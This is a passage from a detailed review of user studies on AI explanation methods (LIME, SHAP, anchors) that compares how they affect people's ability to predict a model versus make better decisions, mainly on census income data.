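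The researchers looked at five outcomes, including how often people changed their answers and how often they relied on the AI inappropriately. Inappropriate reliance meant switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, or keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right. This happened on 22% of the records on average. When the researchers fitted separate linear models for experience, personality and demographics, no characteristic had a clear effect on any outcome, apart from a borderline link between gender and trust. When they combined the three groups, people with higher literacy scores were more confident in the AI, by about 0.1 points on a 0-to-6 scale for each extra question they got right.

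The researchers then tried models that allow curved relationships. In one of these, people with higher literacy scores less often relied on the AI inappropriately. If this holds up, it would be evidence that a machine-learning background improves decisions on the census task. However, the fitted curve was a straight line, so the new result can't come from a bend that the linear models had missed. The researchers also tested many combinations of characteristics and outcomes, which makes it easier to find a link by chance. The link is also not among the significant results of the larger model that included all the characteristics at once.

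The study's design further limits what it can show about charts. Khadar and colleagues admitted only people who got at least half of the literacy questions right, which excluded those with the least knowledge, who should struggle most if training matters. Every participant also saw SHAP charts with the AI's predictions, so a link between literacy and reliance could reflect how people treat AI advice in general.

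Background has a clearer effect on which explanations people like. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 crowd workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. A screening test confirmed the gap, and the groups were similar in age and level of education. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched three robots try to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. All three robots made the same moves. One gave reasons for them in ordinary language, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers.

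The numbers were the values the robot's learning algorithm assigned to each possible action. The researchers did not label them, so participants could not tell which number belonged to which action or what the numbers measured. Participants ranked the robots on intelligence, understandability, friendliness, their confidence in each robot and their willingness to give it a second chance.

The robot that gave reasons did best overall among both the AI students and the crowd workers, but the groups disagreed about the other two robots. The students had about twice the crowd workers' odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that displayed numbers, and the crowd workers had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its moves. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they ranked the robot with the numbers as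 more intelligent. They had learned about this kind of algorithm in class, which seems to have made them respect numbers they had no way to interpret.

Ehsan and colleagues collected rankings and written reasons but did not test whether anyone could predict the robots' moves. Their experiment therefore shows that background is associated with what people think of an explanation, but it did not measure how well they can use it. It also suggests that a machine-learning background can do harm if it leads people to trust a display because it looks technical.

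Working data scientists can also misuse explanation tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore the census income data with SHAP and another interpretability tool, and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Khadar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that professional experience does not prevent misuse. The findings show that a machine-learning background does not guarantee that someone can read a SHAP chart correctly, though lay people might have done worse, since the study had no lay group for comparison.

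Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert's *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021) tested charts and written explanations of the same model's predictions on expert and lay users, and found strong differences between the groups. Lay users preferred the charts but understood them significantly worse than the text. In a second round, lay users understood a combination of the two better than the charts alone. Together with Tambwekar and Gombolay's results, this suggests that people without a technical background do worse with graphical or code-like explanations than with written ones. Hase and Bansal might have found a smaller benefit from LIME charts if they had tested the general public.

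### Domain knowledge

Domain knowledge is more obviously relevant to judging the truth. If a chart shows a large weight on an irrelevant feature, only a reader who knows the subject will notice. Weerts and colleagues chose the census data partly because they wanted participants to know enough about incomes to argue over whether an explanation was reasonable.

The researchers tried to measure this in their second experiment, which was about school results in mathematics. Before the main test, 20 students looked at the details of individual pupils and said whether each detail made a pass more likely, less likely or neither. The researchers compared these judgements with the SHAP values. If charts help by letting people check the model against what they know, the benefit should depend on how closely the charts match their intuition. The researchers found no significant evidence that it did,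 but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

The income frequencies that Zhang and colleagues gave their crowd workers may have been a poor substitute for experience. Someone who has worked in payroll might know that some blue-collar trades pay well in some cities, which is not recorded in the census table. The frequencies summarised the same kind of information the model had already learned from.

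Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, studied this by varying the task. Participants either predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, which most people have some ideas about, or identified the type of forest on a piece of land, which few people have ideas about. The researchers tested whether each of four kinds of explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these goals. On the reoffending task, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to a prediction, the kind that LIME and SHAP produce, met more of the goals than the others did.

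This supports the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to benefit from a feature attribution, but doesn't prove it, because the two tasks differed in other ways, including the features, the model and how strongly people felt about the outcome. If the idea is right, SHAP charts should also have done reasonably well with the census data, since incomes are closer to everyday knowledge than forest cover is.

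Explanations have helped experts doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested factory workers who inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists who looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Some received only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the image that led to the prediction. The heatmaps improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7.

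These are gains in assisted accuracy, the outcome on which SHAP charts failed with the census data. Senoner and colleagues did not give the same tasks to lay people, so their results can't show how much the participants' expertise contributed. The format of the explanation may matter as much. An inspector can use a heatmap to find the right spot, then examine it and see the defect. A reader can learn from a census chart that marriage raised the model's score, but the record contains nothing more to examine about the marriage.

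*Non-task Expert Physicians Benefit from Correct Explainable AI Advice when Reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with physicians who do not specialise in reading X-rays. All received correct diagnostic advice, in some cases with marks on the image to show what it referred to. The non-specialists benefited considerably from marked advice that came from an AI, and the effects were different for radiologists.

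So the doctors with less knowledge of the task gained more from the explanation, which is the reverse of what Wang and Yin's comparison would suggest. Psychologists who study teaching call a similar pattern the expertise reversal effect. The two results are compatible if explanations help people with intermediate knowledge most. A physician who isn't a radiologist may not find a problem unaided but knows enough to recognise it once it is marked, whereas a lay person would not recognise it even then. Neither team tested enough levels of knowledge to confirm this.

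Non-specialists may also have become more accurate because the explanations made them more deferential to the advice. The advice was always correct, so doctors who followed it more often would have improved whether or not they had become better at judging it. Only a test that included some wrong advice could distinguish greater deference from better judgment.

### Instruction within the study

Of the three kinds of training, only instruction is easy to assign at random. Researchers can randomly choose which participants see a tutorial, but not which ones have studied computer science or spent ten years as a radiologist.

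None of the four census teams compared trained with untrained participants, and neither did Khadar and colleagues, who gave everyone four practice records and a tutorial on the AI system. The training may have helped, but we can't tell how much without an untrained group.

Screening tests make the effect of training harder to judge because they can raise a group's average ability without teaching anyone anything. Hase and Bansal's result applies to students who had shown that they understood LIME charts before the test began. Untested users may not get the same benefit from a LIME chart.

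In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) randomly assigned lay people to see either no tutorial or one of several versions before making decisions with a model's help. The versions differed in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning in general or the particular model. Some decisions involved cases unlike those the model had learned from, where a sensible user would trust it less.

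Tutorials in a suitable form reduced over-reliance on the model among people who were already good at the task, but did not change how much weaker performers relied on it. This makes sense, because a warning that a model can be wrong helps only people who can come up with a better answer themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to tutorials, so the result is evidence of cause and effect, unlike any of the comparisons between specialists and lay people.

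However, it concerns lessons about machine learning models, not about reading explanations. A trial that addressed the census conflict more directly would teach half of its participants to add up the bars of a SHAP chart, or to recognise when an anchor no longer applies, and then test everyone on the same records. It would be cheap to run and would show whether Hase and Bansal's students did well with LIME because of their coursework or because someone had explained the charts to them.

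### Where background is only a correlation

People with a technical background differ from others in more than what they have studied. Ehsan and colleagues matched their groups on age and education, but one group consisted of students who had recently taken exams on the relevant algorithms, and the other of people paid to do small online tasks. The course might have led the students to prefer the numbers, or they might have chosen it because they already liked numbers. The same problem applies to Tambwekar and Gombolay's workers, since someone drawn to programming may have been better at following a tree diagram before writing any code.

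The strength of the evidence therefore varies with the outcome. People with a machine-learning background hold different opinions of explanations, and there is some evidence that they are better at predicting a model's behaviour from a tree or a program. Only one exploratory result suggests that this background improves decisions. Domain knowledge seems to matter more for decisions, but in one experiment the less expert doctors benefited, and in another people benefited on the more familiar task. Only instruction has a randomised result, and it concerns reliance on the model.

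Differences in training do not explain the conflict on the census data. Training could have made LIME charts more useful to Hase and Bansal's students than they would have been to the public, but it cannot explain why anchors worked for one group of technically trained students and not for another, or why SHAP charts failed with students of machine learning.

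## Why can an explanation help people predict a model but not make better decisions?

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without helping them judge whether those answers are true. Hase and Bansal chose the records for their forward test so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who had learned to predict that model perfectly could copy its answers when asked what the people in the records really earned, but would be right only half the time, no better than tossing a coin.

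To predict the model, a user needs to know how it gets from a record to an answer, for example that it gives marriage a lot of weight. But judging someone's true income requires knowing how the record relates to real incomes, and especially where the model gets that relation wrong. LIME, SHAP and anchors describe only the model and don't use the true income, so a SHAP chart can accurately show how the model reached a wrong answer.

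In a decision study, people also have little need for help predicting the model's answer, because it is usually on the screen. In some conditions, Zhang and colleagues hid the AI's answer and had people decide whether to hand the record over to the AI. They didn't test SHAP charts in those conditions, because participants could have worked out the answer by comparing the total length of the bars on each side. Being able to work out the answer from the chart helps people in a prediction test, but is redundant when the answer is already shown.

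Knowing how a model works can still improve a decision if the person deciding knows the subject well enough to notice when the model weights a factor wrongly. Some people only need to predict the model. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know what the lender's model will do with the application, even if the model is wrong about who repays. Simulation accuracy is the right measure for the applicant, but not for the loan officer who has to decide whether the model is right.

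### The most that good reliance can add

Even a person who always knew when to trust the AI might gain little from it. Take 100 yes-or-no cases on which the AI alone is right 75 times and the person alone 65 times, the average scores in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment. Let b be the number of cases on which only the person is right. Someone with perfect reliance follows the AI on the 75 cases where it is right and overrides it on those b cases:

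correct decisions with perfect reliance = 75 + b

| Cases out of 100 | If b = 5 | If b = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 45 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 30 |
| Only the person right | 5 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Correct with perfect reliance | 80 | 95 |

The AI and the person are equally accurate in both columns. The ceiling differs by 15 points because they make mostly the same mistakes in the first column and different ones in the second.

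When the person and the AI are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, their answers match, so the person has no obvious reason to look further. A chart that looks absurd might still expose the mistake. But in Zhang and colleagues' SHAP experiment, the software recorded a participant's answer as final whenever it matched the AI's. Participants therefore couldn't correct mistakes they shared with the AI, and nobody could score above 75 + b, however good the charts were.

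Zhang and colleagues suggest that their participants had little to gain because they and the model tended to make the same errors. The income frequencies participants were shown came from the model's own training data. Some participants also knew a person's marital status when the model did not, but this gave them little advantage, since leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis for others to test, and they don't report how often a participant was right when the model was wrong.

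Their main evidence is that people also struggled with the records on which the AI was unsure. That doesn't show that people and the AI made the same mistakes. Two people who guess at random on 20 hard records will each get about ten wrong, but they will share only about five of those errors. If the participants' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, b would have been about 16 and the ceiling about 91. The problem would then have been that when a participant and the AI disagreed, nobody could tell which answer was right.

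Confidence scores alone could not have removed that obstacle. The participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, including the lowest, so a person who knew only the AI's confidence would have done best by always following the AI's answer, with an accuracy of 75%.

A low ceiling also can't explain why people were less accurate than the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) puts the accuracy of AI-assisted participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment at 73%. (Hase's co-author is Mohit Bansal.) Participants would have done slightly better by copying every AI answer, so at least some of their overrides were mistakes.

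People need to know how reliable their own judgment is to override the AI at the right moments. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined this on the census task, with an AI that was correct for 15 of 20 people. In the first study, 94 participants made a prediction, rated their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. About half also saw the AI's confidence, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected more good advice.

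Participants made more mistakes when their confidence didn't match their performance, that is, when they were sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of correcting people's confidence. They asked people to consider why they might be wrong, had them bet on their answers, or told them how often they had been overconfident. In a final study, correcting people's confidence improved their decisions with the AI. They rejected less of its good advice, although they accepted as much of its bad advice as before. So people can make better decisions on the census task without learning more about how the model works.

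### When more trust is enough

In 2019, Lai and Tan asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help. They found that explanations increased both trust in the AI and the accuracy of decisions. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found neither effect with SHAP charts.

The AIs in the two experiments differed greatly in their advantage over people. Lai and Tan's was right 87% of the time, and unaided people were right 51% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing. In that situation, anything that makes people defer to the AI more often will make them more accurate, even if they defer at random. If a person copies the AI on a randomly chosen share t of the cases, then

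assisted accuracy = person's accuracy + t × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

Raising t from 50% to 70% adds about 7 points in Lai and Tan's experiment and 2 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The 2-point gain is too small to detect with groups as small as Zhang and colleagues used.

Zhang and colleagues split Lai and Tan's results by whether the AI's prediction was right or wrong, and found that explanations had made people more willing to accept both kinds. On this reading, explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad in either experiment, and the results differ because trusting the AI indiscriminately improves decisions with one experiment's AI but hardly affects them with the other's.

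A later analysis strongly supports this reading. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) estimated how much each kind of explanation in Lai and Tan's experiment added to people's accuracy. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important added 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of 7 to 13. Highlighting words at random added 7 points, with a range of 3 to 10. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so people could not have gained those 7 points by understanding it. The highlights may have made the AI look more credible, or made people read more closely. LIME may have added a little more, but the two ranges overlap.

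Bansal and colleagues collected eight earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In all seven with comparable figures, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it.

They therefore designed an experiment in which copying the AI would not be the best strategy, by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. They tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted influential words for the reviews and written reasons for the logic questions. One of the researchers was Ribeiro, who had helped create LIME and anchors.

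In every condition, people working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. In terms of the earlier example, b was well above zero and people gained some of it. Explanations still produced no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence, and this can't be because there was nothing to gain. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

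The researchers tried to prevent this by also showing evidence against the AI's answer. In a pilot with the beer reviews, some participants saw only the words that supported the answer, while others also saw the words that counted against it, in a different color. Participants who saw both were less likely to follow wrong advice, but their overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of participants who saw only the supporting words. In the main experiment, an adaptive version that showed both only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy either.

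### Predicting and deciding with the same model

Comparing separate experiments can't show whether the task or something else made the difference. The best evidence comes from researchers who gave the same participants both tasks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had people use a model to help them estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side.

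The model was a formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 crowd workers to five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw a version with either two or eight features, along with either the formula or only the features and the predicted price. The researchers chose apartments where both versions gave the same rounded price, so these four groups received the same advice on all but one apartment.

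After practising on ten apartments, participants worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual sale price. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it, e the participant's own estimate, and p the sale price, the experiment gives three measures:

| What the researchers measured | Formula |
|---|---|
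| Error in predicting the model | \|m − g\| |
| Distance from the model's advice | \|m − e\| |
| Error in judging the price | \|p − e\| |

People who saw the two-feature formula clearly predicted the model best. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version without a formula, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the four groups in how well they judged prices. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, but it could have missed a smaller one.

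Participants would have estimated prices more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary, people without a model missed the sale price by $331,000 on average, people with one by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. Participants who could predict the model still made its estimates worse by adjusting them.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A person who saw the formula could work out that the bathrooms alone had added $1,050,000. But to correct the price, the person also had to notice that hardly anyone would pay $350,000 each for two spare bathrooms.

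People who saw a formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. They also made worse estimates of the sale price of the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, replicated both results. The two-feature formula made people better at predicting the model, but people who saw a formula were, on average, worse at catching the model's largest mistakes. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model.

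Two further experiments help explain why. In one, people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. Those who later saw a formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that the odd apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment. If so, people had the knowledge they needed to correct the price but didn't use it.

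These experiments used a model simple enough to show in full, while LIME and SHAP only partly explain complicated ones, so the result may not apply to the census charts. But if people gain so little from seeing a complete and accurate formula, researchers can't assume a chart that helps people predict a model will also help them judge its answers.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of food to compare predicting an AI's answers with making decisions with its help. A simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four photographs of plates it treated as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

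In the prediction task, 183 people saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either form of explanation. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Those who saw the AI's answer with an explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only its answer and 46% for those with no AI.

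Overall accuracy in the decision task was similar with the two forms of explanation. When the AI was wrong, however, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% of the time with ingredient lists. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a mistake anyone could see by comparing the photographs. The prediction task did not reveal this advantage of similar plates.

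People's preferences also changed with the task. In the prediction task, 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed similar plates. In the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, although people caught fewer of its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. A person who has to predict the AI must study the explanation, whereas a person making a decision can glance at it or ignore it. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the same decision task while talking through their reasoning, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers think that talking aloud forced them to pay attention.

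The tie in the prediction task may not mean that the two forms of explanation are equally helpful. Participants could see the true fat content, so they would have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and assuming the AI was always right. They scored 64%, so many of them may not have understood the task well enough for it to reveal a difference between the two forms.

The findings about similar plates match Dorsch and Moll's account of the 2023 study by Chen, Liao, Vaughan and colleagues, in which similar cases led to more careful checking than feature charts did. That study examined intuition, the person's own contribution to the decision. When people have intuitions about a case that the model lacks, b can be large, and an explanation that prompts them to consult those intuitions can raise accuracy. But participants talked aloud during the study, so they may have engaged with the explanations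 more than they would have at work.

### Does the explanation contain useful information?

When an explanation fails to help, either it lacked the information people needed or people didn't extract that information. Researchers can check whether the explanation contains the information before they recruit participants.

One way to check whether an explanation contains useful information is to test a program instead of a person. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained small machine learning models, which they call agents, on the same material that a participant would see. Each agent learns from examples with known answers and is then tested on new ones. If it does much better with LIME than without, LIME contains information relevant to the question. If it does no better, people are unlikely to benefit either.

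Agents that had learned from 16 examples predicted the census model's output correctly 82.3% of the time without explanations, 89.2% with anchors and 94.2% with LIME. Hase and Bansal's students also did better with LIME than with anchors. This suggests that LIME helped the students more because it contained more of the information they needed to predict the model.

Two differences between the tests weaken that conclusion. The agents saw an explanation of each record they were tested on, and a program can almost work out the model's answer from a LIME chart by adding the weights. The students saw no explanations of the records in their forward test. Their scores also include the counterfactual test, which the agents did not take.

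Chen and colleagues' other two tests show that a method can be informative for one question and useless for another. In one test, people had to say whether the model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the other, they had to detect an error the researchers had put into census training data by replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age of 38. The researchers tested 20 crowd workers with each kind of explanation.

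| What people had to work out | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise if this feature increased? | 69.4% | 41.4% | 48.6% |
| Did the training data contain the age error? | 48.0% | 67.4% | 40.7% |

The reversal on the question about increasing a feature follows from how the methods work. LIME fits a line to the model's behavior near the record, so the sign of a weight indicates which way the output will move. A positive SHAP value means that the person's actual age or working hours raised the output above its starting point, not that a higher value would raise it further. The agents showed the same pattern. After 1,000 examples, they were right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP, and 60.3% without an explanation.

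In the conflicting census results, LIME did well on one task and SHAP did badly on another. The difference in task may not fully explain the conflict, because the two charts look alike but contain different information. Chen and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the chart, because all three of their tests were about the model or its training data and none covered what people really earned.

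Guo and colleagues ask the corresponding question about decisions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every outcome occurs with every combination of available information, and who always chooses the action with the best expected result. Let V be the information, s the truth, a the action, and u(a, s) the payoff, which on the census task could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal decision-maker's average score is

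R(V) = average over V of [the highest expected u(a, s), given V, that any action a can achieve]

Nobody with the same information can do better on average. Guo and colleagues then prove that

R(record, prediction, explanation) = R(record, prediction)

A method like SHAP computes its explanation from the person's record and the model's prediction, so the explanation can rearrange the information they contain about the person's income but can't add to it. If the record includes everything the model used, the prediction adds no information either, and an ideal decision-maker with the record would need neither the SHAP chart nor the AI.

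Real people can't extract all the information in a record, which is why AI advice can help them. But the proof implies that a chart can help only by making people better at using information they could already see.

Guo and colleagues turn this into three measurements. They first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the record compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. They then calculate how much of that gain people miss when they answer unaided. Finally, they measure how much people improve when they receive the explanation.

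Suppose, as an invented example, that an ideal reader of a set of census records would be right 85% of the time, and that people's unaided answers contain enough information to be right 65% of the time. An explanation could then add at most 20 points, so a chart that improves decisions by 2 points achieves a tenth of the possible gain. If the ideal reader could reach only 67%, the same 2 points would be the entire possible gain. A raw difference in accuracy, such as the one between 59% and 61% in the experiment by Weerts and colleagues, isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

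Researchers can also use the framework to test whether people know something that isn't in the record. If an ideal decision-maker does better with the record and people's unaided answers than with the record alone, the people must have added knowledge that the record lacks. Running this test on Zhang and colleagues' data would help to check their suggestion about shared errors, but Guo and colleagues reanalysed other experiments.

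In Lai and Tan's experiment, people's unaided answers captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reader could have learned from the hotel reviews, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own answers lacked, and the measured effects on accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 2. Guo and colleagues write that their framework, applied in advance, would have predicted this failure to improve accuracy.

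Their theory doesn't support a claim that strong, because they also argue that an explanation containing little information can help by directing people to something useful in the case itself. If so, nobody could have known from the content of the highlights that the highlights would fail to direct readers to the right words. The estimates also depend on how the reviews are grouped. No two reviews are identical, so a program has to sort them into clusters before it can calculate how often each outcome occurs.

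Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can improve decisions even if it doesn't let a person verify the AI's answer. For example, a note that the model is often unreliable doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, but it can lead people to rely on knowledge of their own that the model lacks. This challenges a popular view of why explanations fail, which Fok and Weld proposed in 2024, that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the answer.

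## How does the design of a prediction test change which method wins?

Ribeiro and colleagues asked students to predict a model's output, as did Hase and Bansal, but the two studies reached different conclusions about anchors. Their tests differed in whether students could decline to answer, which records they saw, how many explanations they had to remember, and how those explanations looked. Any of these differences could favor one explanation method over another.

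### Permission to say "I don't know"

Ribeiro and colleagues defend human precision, which is measured only on the items a person chose to answer, by arguing that someone who is confident about a model's behavior and often wrong doesn't understand the model. Anchors suit this measure because a student can see when a rule doesn't apply and answer "I don't know". LIME charts don't show when they apply, and students who saw them answered more of the records in every comparison.

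| Data | Explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Score if every "I don't know" became a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 54% |
| Census | One anchor | 100% | 43.1% | 72% |
| Census | One LIME chart | 68.3% | 89.2% | 66% |
| Census | Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 73% |
| Census | Two LIME charts | 89.9% | 78.5% | 81% |
| Released prisoners | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 71% |
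| Released prisoners | One anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 62% |
| Released prisoners | One LIME chart | 98.1% | 55.4% | 77% |
| Released prisoners | Two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 71% |
| Released prisoners | Two LIME charts | 72.9% | 63.1% | 64% |

The last column is a calculation for illustration, not something the team measured. It estimates how students would have scored if they had been obliged to answer every item:

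score = precision × coverage + (1 − coverage) ÷ 2

The formula assumes that a forced answer is right half the time and that students' answers to the other items would have stayed the same. It also treats the published averages as if they came from one large group.

Averaged over the four comparisons, anchors lead LIME by about 13 points in precision but trail by about 3 points in the recalculated score. Each comparison has the same winner on both measures, but the margins change. Anchors' lead shrinks from 32 points to 5 after one explanation on the census data, and from 23 to 6 after two explanations on the prisoner data. LIME's leads in the other two comparisons grow from 2.5 and 0.3 points to 8 and 15.

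Assuming that students would have guessed declined items correctly half the time lowers the score for anchors more than for LIME, because students with anchors declined far more items. That assumption may be about right for the census data, where students did little better than chance before they saw an explanation. On the prisoner data, they were already right on 83.1% of the records they chose to answer, so their forced guesses would probably have been right more than half the time. If forced guesses were right about 60% of the time, the two methods would tie on average. Requiring an answer therefore removes anchors' overall advantage, but doesn't by itself produce a clear win for LIME.

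A simulation in the same paper suggests why LIME does better on the census data once coverage counts. Ribeiro and colleagues programmed an artificial user that answered from a LIME explanation only when the linear model gave a high enough probability. They set the threshold so that this user was as precise as one with anchors. A LIME explanation then let the artificial user predict 17% to 22% of the census records, depending on the model, while an anchor applied to 8% to 11%. On loan records, an anchor covered more (17% to 29%) than a LIME explanation (5% to 12%). The team points out that no real person could choose the threshold so well, because it was tuned on the test records.

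Whether a test should let people abstain depends on how they will use the explanation. An employee who can pass unclear cases to a colleague mainly needs to be right about the cases she keeps. A loan applicant has one application and needs a prediction for it, even if no rule applies.

### Different records and more to remember

Hase and Bansal tested students on equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions so that students could not score well by guessing true incomes. Suppose a person judges incomes correctly 70% of the time, a model is right on 83.5% of ordinary records, and their mistakes are unrelated. Without knowing anything about the model, the person would match its output on 63% of those records (0.7 × 0.835 + 0.3 × 0.165). On balanced records, the person would match it 50% of the time.

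This control probably explains little of the anchors result on the census data. The 2018 students did so poorly before they saw an explanation that knowledge of incomes can't have helped them much.

Balancing also changes which records people see, and this may have hurt anchors. Models tend to make mistakes on records near the boundary between the two outputs, so a test in which half the predictions are mistakes probably contains many such records. Anchors for these records can be as long as the blue-collar man's nine-condition rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a LIME chart may be preferable for them. Neither team measured how much difference this makes.

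The number of explanations probably mattered too. The students in 2018 had only one or two rules to remember, whereas Hase and Bansal's students saw 16 explained examples in the forward test, and some said they struggled to retain what they had learned. An anchor helps only a reader who remembers its conditions, and only with records that meet them. A student can get a general impression from 16 LIME charts, such as that marriage usually counts towards a high income, and apply it to anyone.

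Ribeiro and colleagues also developed a way to pick a small set of explanations that together apply to as many records as possible. In their simulations, ten well-chosen explanations could cover about half of the records. Hase and Bansal did not use this procedure because it had no equivalent for prototypes or decision-boundary explanations. They concede that using it might have improved the results for LIME and anchors in the forward test.

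Both teams tested students on different records from the ones the explanations covered. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing. Reusing items would make the test trivial with LIME, because its explanation includes the model's predicted probability and the reader can copy the answer.

### What an anchor leaves open

Dorsch and Moll argue that anchors are poorly suited to counterfactual tests. The reason lies in the formal definition. Let f be the model, x the original record, z another record and A the rule. The rule qualifies as an anchor if

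P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ 0.95

When z fails any of the conditions, the model can give either output, because the definition makes the rule sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

One film review in the counterfactual test read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and the model classed it as positive. The anchor was the word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the model's output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Hase and Bansal explain that the anchor doesn't apply to a sentence without its word, so students couldn't tell from it that the model would now class the review as negative.

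The LIME chart for this review was no more helpful. It listed five words with weights below 0.04 in magnitude, compared with a baseline of 0.91, so changing those words seemed unlikely to reverse the prediction. After seeing explanations, students answered correctly in 7 of 13 cases, and no method improved their accuracy.

LIME worked better on a review that said the film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME's chart showed positive weights for "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight for "sucks". Because the altered review kept the two positive words and "bothers" means much the same as "sucks", a student could work out that the prediction would stay positive. Among students with LIME or prototype explanations, 5 of 6 answers were right, up from 3 of 6.

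However, the separate results for the two tests give little support to Dorsch and Moll's argument. With census records and film reviews combined, anchors raised accuracy by 5.66 points in the counterfactual test and LIME raised it by 5.25. Anchors did worse than LIME only in the forward test. This pattern is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but it could be chance, because neither method's gain was statistically significant in either test.

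Anchors can still help in a counterfactual test because many edits leave their conditions intact, and the prediction then almost always stays the same. In Hase and Bansal's test, a failed condition also suggests that the prediction changed, because they chose the altered copies so that the prediction had a 50% chance of changing. They also checked that students understood this.

Suppose the prediction changes for 50 of 100 edited records. The rule still holds for 25 of the 50 records whose prediction stays the same, but for only 1 of the 50 whose prediction changes. It then fails for 74 records, and the prediction changes for 49 of them. A student who assumes that a failed rule means a changed prediction will be right for 66% of those 74, even though the assumption doesn't follow logically. The same assumption would be a poor guess in a test where most edits left the prediction unchanged.

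### Was display the only difference left?

The only explanation Dorsch and Moll can offer for the differing forward-test results is how the two teams displayed anchors, but the tests differed in at least four other ways.

| Part of the test | 2018 experiment | 2020 experiment | Likely effect of the 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure answers | "I don't know" allowed | Answer required | Hurts anchors |
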